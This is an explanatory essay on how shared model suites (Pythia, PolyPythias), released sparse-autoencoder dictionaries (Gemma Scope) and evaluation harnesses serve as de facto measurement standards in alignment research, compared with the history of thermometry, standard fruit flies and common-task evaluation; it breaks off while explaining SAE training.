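# Shared model suites, released dictionaries and evaluation harnesses as standards in AI alignment research

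## What must a shared standard do for findings to add up?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to find out whether they do. Much of it consists of experiments on language models, which are large networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. During the 2020s, groups with no formal connection came to run these experiments on the same few openly released models, with the same published analysis tools and testing software. Groups adopted them because they were free and saved months of work. Each is a *de facto standard*, a common reference that many groups use by habit or convenience, without a formal decision.

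### An object, an instrument and a procedure

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives researchers a common object of study. It is a *model suite*, a family of models trained in the same way at several sizes and released for study. The release includes many *checkpoints* of each model, which are copies of its parameters saved at different points in training. Two groups who download the same checkpoint have identical parameters, so any difference in their findings is not due to a difference in the model.

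Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, is an example of a shared instrument. When a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for each piece of that text. Activations are hard to read directly. Gemma Scope is a collection of *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This set is called the *dictionary*, and each entry in it is a *latent*. A latent might respond to passages about legal disputes, for example, or it might match no concept that the model uses.

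Testing software supplies a common procedure. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, and an *evaluation harness* is software that presents those tasks to a model, collects its answers and scores them. Well-known harnesses include lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI, HELM from Stanford University and Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute. Inspect also runs tests of agents, which need a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools, prompts and a loop so that it can act as an agent. Researchers can share a procedure without choosing the same tests. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop lm-evaluation-harness, provide considered defaults for how to run each benchmark but let users decide which benchmarks matter (*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024).

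### Why none of these is a unit

None of this yet amounts to a unit of measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, a "measurement standard" can be either an abstract rule, such as the definition of the metre, or a concrete thing that people treat as exemplary, such as the metal bar that served as the standard metre until 1960. A working unit has both a definition of the quantity and instruments or procedures that approximately satisfy it.

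Alignment researchers share many concrete objects but have very few defined quantities or units. Pythia is a reference object with no quantity attached to it, and nobody reports another model's honesty as a multiple of Pythia's. A latent does yield a number, but the size of that number depends on the latent's dictionary, and nothing outside the dictionary defines its unit. A benchmark score comes closest to a defined quantity, but a score of 70% still depends on the benchmark's questions, how they are asked and the rule for marking answers.

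The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes an instrument's reading from a measurement outcome. A reading is a fact about the instrument, such as the digits on its display or the marks on a questionnaire. An outcome is a claim about the object, usually with an uncertainty, such as that it has a mass of 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. Inferring an outcome from a reading requires assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings. A harness produces readings, so someone who reports a model's score as its level of reasoning ability or honesty is inferring an outcome, often without stating the assumptions.

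A shared resource can be useful without being a unit. Two less demanding properties affect whether findings add up. *Comparability* means that two groups' results can be set side by side because their methods are the same or differ only in small, known ways. *Cumulation* means that later work can rely on, extend or correct earlier findings instead of starting again.

A benchmark can be a de facto standard and still produce scores that can't be compared across papers. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, is one of the most widely reported tests of language models. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison of three independent implementations of it, the original code and the versions in HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. The three gave widely different scores and ranked the models in different orders. If one company reports 64% for its model and another reports 61% for a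 rival model, each using its own code, nobody can tell from the two scores which model did better. A third group that wants to build on the comparison has to rerun both models under one implementation, which it can't do if one of the companies has not released its model.

Making findings comparable does not guarantee that they will add up. Two groups could run identical code on identical models and get exactly the same number, but that number could still be useless to later researchers.

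### Regnault's thermometers

Thermometry had a version of this problem, which Hasok Chang reconstructs in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). By the eighteenth century, instrument makers could mark a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the interval into equal degrees. Thermometers with different liquids then agreed at 0 and 100 but disagreed in between. In figures from Chang's book, reproduced in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26 when a mercury thermometer reads 50.

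Nobody can observe temperature directly, so the experimenter infers it from something visible, such as the volume of a liquid, using a law that connects the two. To test that law, the experimenter would already need to know the temperatures. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) explains that choosing the right substance for a thermometer seemed to require the scale that the substance was supposed to provide.

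One attempted solution was to calculate what the temperature ought to be. In the 1770s Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and checked each thermometer against the calculated result. At a calculated 40 degrees, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc concluded that mercury was best. But his calculation relied on another unverified law, that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton, who thought this false, replied that until someone settled the point there was little use in mixing water to find the true mean temperature.

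Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist who published his results in 1847, required only that thermometers of a single type still give matching readings after he changed something about them that ought not to matter. If their readings differ, they cannot all be giving the true temperature. For mercury thermometers, he varied the glass. The table gives some of his readings in °C, from the NYU notes, with the gap calculated by subtraction.

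| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Both mercury instruments matched at 100°C, so a laboratory that checked only the fixed points would have noticed no difference between them. Regnault tested air thermometers by varying the density of the air inside. Two instruments, with air at pressures of about 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury at 0°C, differed by 0.17°C near 156°C, 0.04°C near 239°C and 0.29°C near 340°C. Regnault chose air for all his later work above 100°C.

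The test is appealing because it presupposes so little. It needs no theory of heat, though it does need what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. It is hard to see how anyone could measure anything without that principle. Regnault's apparatus did contain a mercury thermometer, the type of instrument he was discrediting, to estimate the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate because the tubes held little air, mercury's errors were small at the temperatures involved, and the test concerned only whether the final readings agreed.

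There is a philosophical dispute about what a result like this can establish. The physicist Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most uniformly until someone picks a standard fluid, which would make the choice a convention. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, answers that the choice of air rested on detailed experiments showing that some fluids gave more reproducible results than others. Tal seems right, and this matters for software and models too, because a standard first adopted for convenience can still be put to a test that it might fail.

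Passing that test did not mean the air thermometer gave true temperatures. When Regnault compared air with another gas, which the NYU notes give as sulfuric acid, the two thermometers differed by 2.95°C near 320°C, so "use a gas" was not a sufficient rule. The test also could not have settled which thermometer to use if several types had each been self-consistent but disagreed with one another. According to further NYU notes on the book, Regnault never showed that air expands linearly with temperature, and his tests stopped at around 340°C. Later experiments by James Joule and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the absolute scale Thomson had derived from thermodynamics, according to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*. By then experimenters had an instrument stable enough to make the comparison worthwhile.

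### The standard fly and the common task

A shared object of study, unlike a shared thermometer, raises the question of whether findings about it hold for anything else. In the 1910s Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University began to map the positions of genes on the chromosomes of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, recounts that wild flies were poor material for mapping because results varied, even within one species, with the flies' origin, food and temperature. Sceptics could suspect that gene mapping worked only at Columbia. The group first tried correction factors, which did not help enough, and then standardised the food, culture bottles and breeding procedures, which helped more. Finally, over about a decade, Calvin Bridges removed troublesome genes and assembled chromosomes from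 many stocks until crosses gave the results that Mendelian theory predicted. Since before the mapping began, the group had also sent free stocks to any qualified researcher who asked, which made its fly the standard worldwide. Results now agreed across laboratories, but partly because the geneticists had built the theory's expectations into the animal, which could no longer survive outside a laboratory. Agreement between fly laboratories could not show whether a finding in the standard fly held for wild flies, let alone for other species.

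Speech and language research standardised the contest instead. In the 1980s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began to organise its programmes around what Liberman, in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, calls a "common task": a formal quantitative metric, a body of shared training data and an open competition to compare approaches. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit the programme manager Charles Wayne with restarting funding this way after a long slump, when in their view no other kind of programme could have won money in America. According to an abstract for a talk at the AAAS (2011) meeting, the method began as a safeguard against fraud and turned out to be an extraordinarily effective way for researchers to exchange technical knowledge. Donoho, in *50 years of data science*, considers it the crucial and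 underappreciated reason for the success of predictive modelling. It clearly helped findings add up, because a team could take last year's best method, change one part and see whether the score rose. This worked partly because everyone trained on the same data, which is no longer the case. Today's language models learn from huge crawls of the internet, and as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* points out, evaluators neither know nor control what a model was trained on, so a higher score may reflect more training on similar material. The common task also never showed whether the metric was the right one.

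### Four questions for a shared resource

The three histories suggest what to ask of any shared model, dictionary or harness.

1. Do copies of the standard agree? Two downloads of one file agree perfectly, which proves no more than reading one thermometer twice. The informative comparison is Regnault's, between instruments that people made separately and that differ only in ways that should not matter. For a model or a dictionary, the obvious variation is the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so that changing it gives an otherwise identical run. For a harness, it is a second implementation of the same benchmark.

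2. Is the uncertainty known? Regnault's air thermometers differed by up to about 0.3°C. Given that figure, two laboratories reporting 300.0°C and 300.2°C have no disagreement to explain, while laboratories reporting 300°C and 305°C do. A two-point lead on a benchmark is just as uninterpretable as a two-degree difference until someone has found out how far the score moves when nothing of interest has changed.

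3. Does a finding transfer beyond the reference object? This is the question the fly raises. Researchers pick a small open model because it is cheap and well documented, and those properties are no evidence that it resembles the systems people are worried about.

4. Does the measurement track the property of interest? Psychologists call this *construct validity*: whether a score measures the property it is said to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a demanding version from Denny Borsboom, on which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A model could score higher on a test of honesty because it knows more facts, and its honesty would then have had nothing to do with the gain.

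A resource can do well on some of these and badly on others. The standard fly gave consistent results but left open whether they would transfer. It makes sense to check for agreement first, as Regnault did. If the kind of glass changes a mercury thermometer's reading by six degrees, there is no single reading to compare with the true temperature.

### Standardising too early

Putting agreement first is risky because a field can settle on a quantity that is easy to reproduce, build years of results on it, and only then find that it was the wrong one. By then, changing the standard means losing comparison with everything already published. Kohler notes that many biologists of the time thought the fly geneticists had made this kind of mistake, giving up relevance to embryology and evolution for abundant data on chromosomes.

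The worry is greater when the property may not be a single quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that concepts such as poverty and social exclusion are too multifaceted to put on one scale without losing part of their meaning, and that they need several measures, chosen according to the purpose. Honesty and harmlessness in an AI system seem more like poverty than like temperature in this respect. If so, a standard "honesty score" would be a mistake even if two laboratories could reproduce it well.

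People can correct a provisional standard by using it, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration. Investigators start from inherited standards that they know to be imperfect, and use them to get results that help them find and correct the imperfections. Granados Mateo gives the freezing point of mercury as an example. Henry Cavendish, measuring it in the eighteenth century, had to assume that mercury contracted regularly all the way down to its freezing point, which nobody had shown. Later Claude Pouillet measured the same point with an air thermometer, a bismuth-copper thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. None of these was beyond doubt, but their readings converged on about −40°C. On this view, waiting for a perfect standard would have been a worse mistake than using imperfect ones, because investigators could only develop better standards by working with the ones they had.

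This is a good reply for temperature, but Tal doubts that it carries over to questionnaires about well-being and quality of life, because the validity of such measures depends partly on ethical considerations that vary with the context, and repeated stabilisation may not settle those. Alignment seems to fall between the two cases. Researchers can test whether two dictionaries of one model agree, and can improve the answer by iteration, much as Regnault's successors did. But what should count as deception or harm is partly a question about values.

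Even on the experimental side, correcting errors depended on independent instruments and detailed records, and a field can lack either. Pouillet had several instruments that worked on different principles, so comparing them could reveal an error in one. If every group tests for a property with the same benchmark in the same harness, their results will agree, and a flaw in the benchmark will affect all of them. A later reader can convert a mercury reading from 1840 if the experimenter recorded the kind of glass, but can't do the same for a benchmark score published without its prompt, scoring rule and software version.

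## What do shared model suites such as Pythia hold fixed?

If two language models from different companies behave differently, the cause could be a difference in their size, the text they learned from, the order of that text or any of dozens of engineering decisions. EleutherAI trained Pythia to rule out most of these causes. Biderman and colleagues varied model size, kept the data and training procedure as constant as they could, and accepted that some models might perform worse as a result.

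### One collection of text in one order

The original Pythia release has models in eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Researchers abbreviate these as 70M, 1.4B and so on. The suite now also includes 14M and 31M models.

All of the models were trained on the Pile, a curated collection of English text. In each training step, the model processes a batch of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The training program then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. One batch is 2,097,152 tokens, so 143,000 steps come to about 300 billion tokens. Every model size received the same batches in the same order.

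EleutherAI also trained a second set of the eight models on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, bringing the original release to sixteen models. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, so these models went through it about one and a half times, while the models trained on the standard Pile did not complete one pass through its 334 billion. Comparing the two sets is an imperfect test of deduplication, because the second set saw fewer near-duplicates but read some documents twice. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication, and no evidence that the second pass hurt benchmark scores.

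To keep the suite uniform, Pythia departs from common practice for its small models. Those under 1 billion parameters were trained with batches four to eight times the usual size, and they share an arrangement of layers that engineers generally recommend only for models above 6 billion. They still performed about as well as same-sized models in OPT, an earlier open suite.

The learning rate, however, does change with size. It controls how far each step moves the parameters, and it is about eight times higher for the 70M model than for the 12B one. The models also differ in shape. The 410M model has 24 layers, while the 1B model has 16 layers that are twice as wide, so differences between those two may come from shape as well as size.

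### 143, 144 or 154 checkpoints

EleutherAI saved each model before training began, then at steps that doubled from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step.

| Training steps saved | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … 512 | 10 |
| 1,000, 2,000, … 143,000 | 143 |
| Total | 154 |

Later papers give different totals because they leave out different rows. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues, 2024) counts 143 checkpoints, which is the third row alone. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak, 2024) counts 144, which adds the untrained model. Biderman and colleagues also give 144 for the evenly spaced checkpoints, before adding the ten early ones to reach 154. The undercount did not harm Armeni's study, since six of the 18 checkpoints it tested come from the early ten. But a group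 that believed only the evenly spaced checkpoints existed would have none between the untrained model and one trained on 2.1 billion tokens, and models change a great deal in that interval.

The release also includes a script that reproduces the dataloader, the program that fed text to the models, so a researcher can see what any batch contained. The checkpoint at step 3,000 was trained on exactly the first 3,000 batches, or about 6.3 billion tokens. A researcher can therefore count how often a phrase had occurred by a given point in training, or go back to a checkpoint, change the text that came next and resume training.

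### Three experiments on the training text

Biderman and colleagues ran three experiments to demonstrate this, and in the first they changed the training text. They took four of the deduplicated models (70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B) and repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) from an earlier checkpoint, using the same text but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4B model they also repeated the last 21%. They then tested the models on WinoBias, which measures whether a model picks the stereotypical pronoun for an occupation, and CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether it assigns a higher probability to a stereotyping sentence than to a less stereotyped counterpart. Bias on WinoBias fell at every size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotypical pronoun to favouring the other one. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, and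 the models lost little general language ability.

This experiment is well controlled because the altered run and the original start from identical parameters and process the same text in the same order, apart from the pronouns. The pronouns are therefore the obvious explanation for any large difference. The measurement is weaker, because CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the models' bias was changing or the benchmark was unreliable.

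The second experiment asked whether models memorise text more if they meet it late in training. Several members of the team expected so, because the model would have had less time to absorb late text into its general representation. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If position makes no difference, memorised sequences should occur at a constant average rate, and the number in a batch should follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ per batch, the probability of finding k of them is then

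P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

For the 12B model, the counts fitted this distribution very well on both versions of the Pile. So a developer can't protect sensitive text by putting it at the start of training. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting it there, so that the developer can detect any memorisation before the run ends. They chose the 32-token length largely arbitrarily, and a looser definition of memorisation might give a different answer.

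The third experiment tested how the frequency of terms in the training data affects accuracy on arithmetic and factual questions. Earlier work had found that models answer better when the terms in a question are common in their training data, but nobody had followed this through training. The team asked the deduplicated models to add and multiply, with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they compared the average accuracy with how often that number had appeared in the text up to that checkpoint. They made a similar comparison for trivia questions, using the names in them. In models of 2.8B parameters and above, a correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training. It was largely absent from smaller models, most of which could rarely do the tasks. For multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common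 tenth of numbers and the least common tenth widened as training went on.

Nobody changed the frequencies here, so common numbers might be easier for some other reason. The finding also depends on the large models. The claim that the effect starts at 2.8B is based on a handful of models with one run each, whereas the memorisation result draws on a huge number of batches within a run.

### What other groups found in the same checkpoints

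Armeni and colleagues tested a simple form of short-term memory by giving each model a short story in which a character reads a list of three nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. If the model can retrieve the nouns, its loss on them (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each word) should be much lower the second time. The score is the percentage by which the loss falls between the first and second lists. In a control condition where the second list contained unrelated nouns, the score stayed below 10%.

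The ability appeared abruptly in all the models they tested, from 14M to 12B parameters. In most sizes, the score began to rise after about 1 billion tokens and levelled off at about 4 billion, roughly 1% of the way through training. The two smallest models took until about 20 billion tokens and finished at around 80%, while the others came close to 100%. The checkpoints don't allow more precise timing, because most of the change takes place between three saved copies, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 (about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens).

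The same paper compares the growth of retrieval with the growth of benchmark scores. For the 12B model, the correlation is about 0.95 on four benchmarks. I think this is weak evidence that retrieval supports the other abilities, since almost any two things that improve during training will correlate.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits at every checkpoint in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters, on four simple tasks. A *circuit* is a small part of a model's network of components that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task. Many of these components are *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. One of the tasks was indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

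Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most model sizes. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the IOI task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Armeni and colleagues measured behaviour rather than components and found that the ability to repeat a list emerged at about the same point as induction heads, which a model needs for that task. Earlier work on other models also found that induction heads emerged at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, so the timing is probably not peculiar to Pythia.

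After that, individual heads changed function. In the 160M model, one head acted as a name-mover from about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another, which predicted the next item in a sequence such as days of the week, lost that role late in training just as a different head acquired it. But the model kept solving the IOI task in much the same way. Tigges and colleagues divided the method into three stages and measured how much of each stage's effect came from heads of the expected type. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final stage, and they did not shift when individual heads changed function.

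This matters for anyone who wants to build on an earlier circuit study. A claim about a specific head, such as "head 6 in layer 4 moves names", may be false a few thousand training steps later, while "some heads move names, using information from other heads about which name to ignore" seems to hold after further training and in models of different sizes. Even the more general description differed slightly between sizes, since the 160M circuit lacked one type of head that the larger models used. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits may be less stable on harder tasks, which models could solve in more than one way.

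Nicolini and colleagues draw a less convincing conclusion from the same checkpoints. In the smaller models, they studied the last layer, which turns an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its weights spread out for much of training and then split into two groups, at about 80,000 steps in the 70M model and 105,000 in the 160M model. They take this as a sign that the weights have settled, and propose stopping training there to save energy. But the circuits in the 160M model were still changing late in training, so a stable last layer doesn't mean the rest of the model has finished. The learning rate also falls steadily after its early peak in every Pythia run, which by itself makes weights move less. Because the whole suite uses one schedule, it is hard to separate the effect of more training from that of a smaller learning rate.

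### One run per size

In the circuit study, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned the IOI task fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the pace of the 160M model. Very large models may be slower to learn this task, or those two runs may have started from unlucky parameters, in which case a second 12B model might have learned it quickly. The original suite can't distinguish these explanations because it has only one run per size on each version of the Pile.

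A finding that holds at every model size may still depend on the order of the training data. All the Pythia models processed the same text in the same order, so if an ability appears at 3 billion tokens in all of them, the reason could be something about that stretch of text. Holding the order fixed makes the models comparable with one another, but comparing them can't reveal an effect of the order that they all share.

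van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, supplied part of the missing control. They trained nine more models at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), which gives ten runs per size with the original and adds about 7,000 checkpoints. Each new seed changed both the initial parameters and the way the text was shuffled into batches. The models still learned from the same dataset, with the same code and settings.

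The runs agreed well on average accuracy. Models began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, whatever their seed or size, and most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 100,000. The timing hardly changed even though the order of the text differed between these runs, which supports the timing results above, but only indirectly. Van der Wal and colleagues did not search for circuits in the new runs, and they leave open how their training phases relate to the formation of induction heads.

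They also trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations. The amount of information the probes could extract followed similar curves in all five model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. Within this range, a small model is a good guide to how a larger one develops.

Agreement was much worse on individual answers. To measure it they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

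κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Between runs with different seeds, kappa settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means the two models chose the same option about 62.5% of the time. They differed on more than a third of the questions even though they had nearly the same total score.

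Some disagreement is inevitable between models that often have to guess, but it limits what a researcher can safely conclude from one training run. A 160M model's accuracy will probably be similar with another seed, while an explanation of why it got question 37 wrong may apply only to that run.

Two of the fifty runs, both 410M models (seeds 3 and 4), went badly wrong, with sudden spikes in loss and unusually low accuracy. Luckily, the original 410M model was not one of them. If it had been, researchers would have used an unusually weak 410M model for two years and might have developed theories to explain why models of that size performed poorly.

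Nobody has published the equivalent check for Pythia's five larger sizes. If the failure rate at those sizes were one run in five, as it was at 410M, the chance that at least one of the five original runs was bad would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. I don't take this figure literally, because two bad runs out of ten are far too few to estimate a rate, and a loss spike in a 12B run would probably have been noticed. But the results that depend on the large models, such as the frequency effect that begins at 2.8B and the reversal of bias at 6.9B, have not been tested against a second seed.

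Recognising a bad run from its parameters alone would be useful. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and fitted a model that assigns every checkpoint to one of five states. The two bad runs went through the states in an abnormal order and departed from the others long before their accuracy fell. A classification learned from the 31M, 70M or 160M models could identify them. But the regression behind this had only ten 410M runs to fit, two of them extreme. It also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to make reliable predictions, which is too late to save much computing time.

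The new seeds also bear on the question the pronoun experiment left open. Gender-bias scores varied widely between seeds, and van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences in bias. If they are right, the CrowS-Pairs half of the pronoun result deserves less confidence than the WinoBias half. One group recorded a doubt about its own measurement, and two years later an overlapping group had the runs to investigate it, which is a modest case of research building on earlier work.

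### Trading size against repetition

Other open suites involve different trade-offs. The table combines figures from Biderman and colleagues and van der Wal and colleagues. For GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM, the last column gives the number of checkpoints for the model with the fewest in each suite.

| Suite | Sizes | Trained models | Checkpoints per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125M–20B | 6 | 30 |
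| OPT | 125M–175B | 9 | 2 |
| BLOOM | 560M–176B | 5 | 8 |
| Pythia (original release) | 70M–12B | 16 | 154 |
| PolyPythias, with original runs | 14M–410M | 50 | 154 |
| MultiBERTs | one size | 25 | final only, plus 28 for five runs |
| GPT-2 reruns | 124M and 355M | 10 | 600 |

None of these combines large models, frequent checkpoints and repeated seeds, presumably because of the cost. The closest attempt was a set of ten 7B models with the Llama 2 architecture, each trained on 210 billion tokens from a different seed. Its makers analysed 21 checkpoints but had not released them by the time *PolyPythias* was published, so other groups could read the conclusions but not build on the models.

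Testing a second family of models with a similar range of sizes and checkpoints would show whether a finding about Pythia holds elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues considered OLMo, a newer open family from the Allen Institute for AI, but left it out because some of its checkpoints were missing in 2024, so they could not say whether their findings hold beyond Pythia. The Pythia models all share an architecture and a training set-up.

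Pythia is also limited by what its models can do. At every size up to 410M, the PolyPythias runs were no better than random on four of the eight benchmarks that van der Wal and colleagues used for accuracy, so researchers can't use those sizes to study how a model learns to succeed at those four. The release also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train their models further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and much alignment research concerns those behaviours. The pronoun experiment is a reasonable template for studying this later training, but a researcher would have to add it to Pythia first.

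### GPT-2 small, a shared model without a shared measure

Some of the best-known findings about circuits come from GPT-2 small, which nobody designed as a reference model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, with one checkpoint each. Interpretability researchers settled on the smallest, which has 124M parameters and takes little compute to run. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit in GPT-2 small for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls it the most studied circuit in any language model.

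Everyone who studies this circuit has the same parameters, so the first of the questions in the previous section hardly arises. What they lack is an agreed way to say how good the circuit is. The usual criterion is *faithfulness*, the extent to which the circuit alone reproduces what the full model does. To measure it, a researcher runs the model while *ablating* everything outside the circuit, which means overwriting those activations so that they carry no useful information about the prompt. For the IOI task, the researcher then looks at the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one:

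faithfulness = (gap with everything outside the circuit ablated ÷ gap in the full model) × 100%

A result of 100% means the circuit separates the names as well as the full model does, and a negative result means it scores the wrong name higher. Wang and colleagues reported 87%.

Miller and colleagues kept the model and the circuit the same and varied the measurement. One choice is what to replace an activation with. Zeros are the simplest option, but researchers can also use the activation's average over many prompts (mean ablation) or its value on a different prompt (resample ablation). Another choice is whether to replace a component's whole output or only the connections outside the circuit. A third is whether to make the replacement at every position in the sentence or only at those the circuit specifies.

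These choices changed the score a lot. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole components, and ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The combination that best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well over 100%. That is hard to count as success, because the circuit separates the names more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain.

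The score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose that the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first and then dividing gives the circuit a score of 5/5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher figures in their real data too. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be near 100% even if the circuit does badly on many prompts.

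Some of the variation in faithfulness scores comes from legitimate differences in what researchers are testing for. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny model that they compiled from a program, so that its correct circuit was known in advance. The model reports what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its components needs each character's position to do this. Positions are the same in every input, so if a researcher swaps in an activation from another input, the position information survives and the connection that carries it looks unnecessary. If the researcher replaces the activation with zeros, the information disappears and the model fails without that connection. Either circuit can be correct, depending on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task. In the IOI case, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to say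 a name at all, while mean ablation tests only for the choice between names.

Confusing the two has already led to a mistaken conclusion. An earlier study used this small model to compare three automatic methods of finding circuits. The methods relied on resampling, but the study judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, which none of them fully recovered. When Miller and colleagues ran the methods on connections and judged them against the resampling circuit, all three scored perfectly.

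I don't think this defence covers everything. Some choices have nothing to do with what the task is, such as whether to average before or after dividing, or how many prompts to use when computing a mean activation. Yet the score rose steadily with the number of prompts. These choices resemble the glass in Regnault's mercury thermometers, which affected the reading even though it shouldn't have.

Miller and colleagues surveyed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same method. They recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely and say which task they expect the circuit to perform. They also released a software library, AutoCircuit, that implements many of the options. Two groups can use it to run the same ablation, but they still have to agree on which one.

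The Pythia work on the same task shows why such an agreement is needed. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 87% for GPT-2 small. They ablated connections, substituting activations from a prompt with the two names' roles reversed. Wang and colleagues ablated components, substituting average activations over prompts with three unrelated names. The 80% was also a threshold set for the search, whereas the 87% was a finished circuit's score. The descriptions of the mechanism can still be compared. Both circuits use name-mover heads, guided by other heads that signal which name to avoid. They differ in the effect of copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of names that have already appeared. These heads made the answer worse in GPT-2 small and better in Pythia.

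## What is a released dictionary, and do two of one model agree?

Attention heads are part of the model, but someone has to train an SAE on the model's activations to obtain latents, and a second training run may produce different ones. If a developer releases one dictionary of latents and everybody uses it, groups can at least discuss the same latents. But a finding might then depend on that dictionary, and nobody would notice until they tried another one.

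### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe an SAE as an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values, f(x), and the decoder turns that list into a reconstruction of the activation, x̂:

f(x) = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

If the activation has n numbers, the list has M, one for each latent, and M is much larger than n. Multiplying W_enc, a matrix with one row per latent, by x measures how far the activation points in each row's direction. The bias b_enc then moves each of those numbers up or down. JumpReLU sets any number below a threshold, θ, to zero and leaves any number above it unchanged. Training sets a separate threshold for each latent. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.4 becomes 0 and 2.0 remains 2.0.

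The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Each column is a direction of length 1. To reconstruct the activation, the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results to a constant vector, b_dec. Almost all the values are zero, so only a few directions contribute.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

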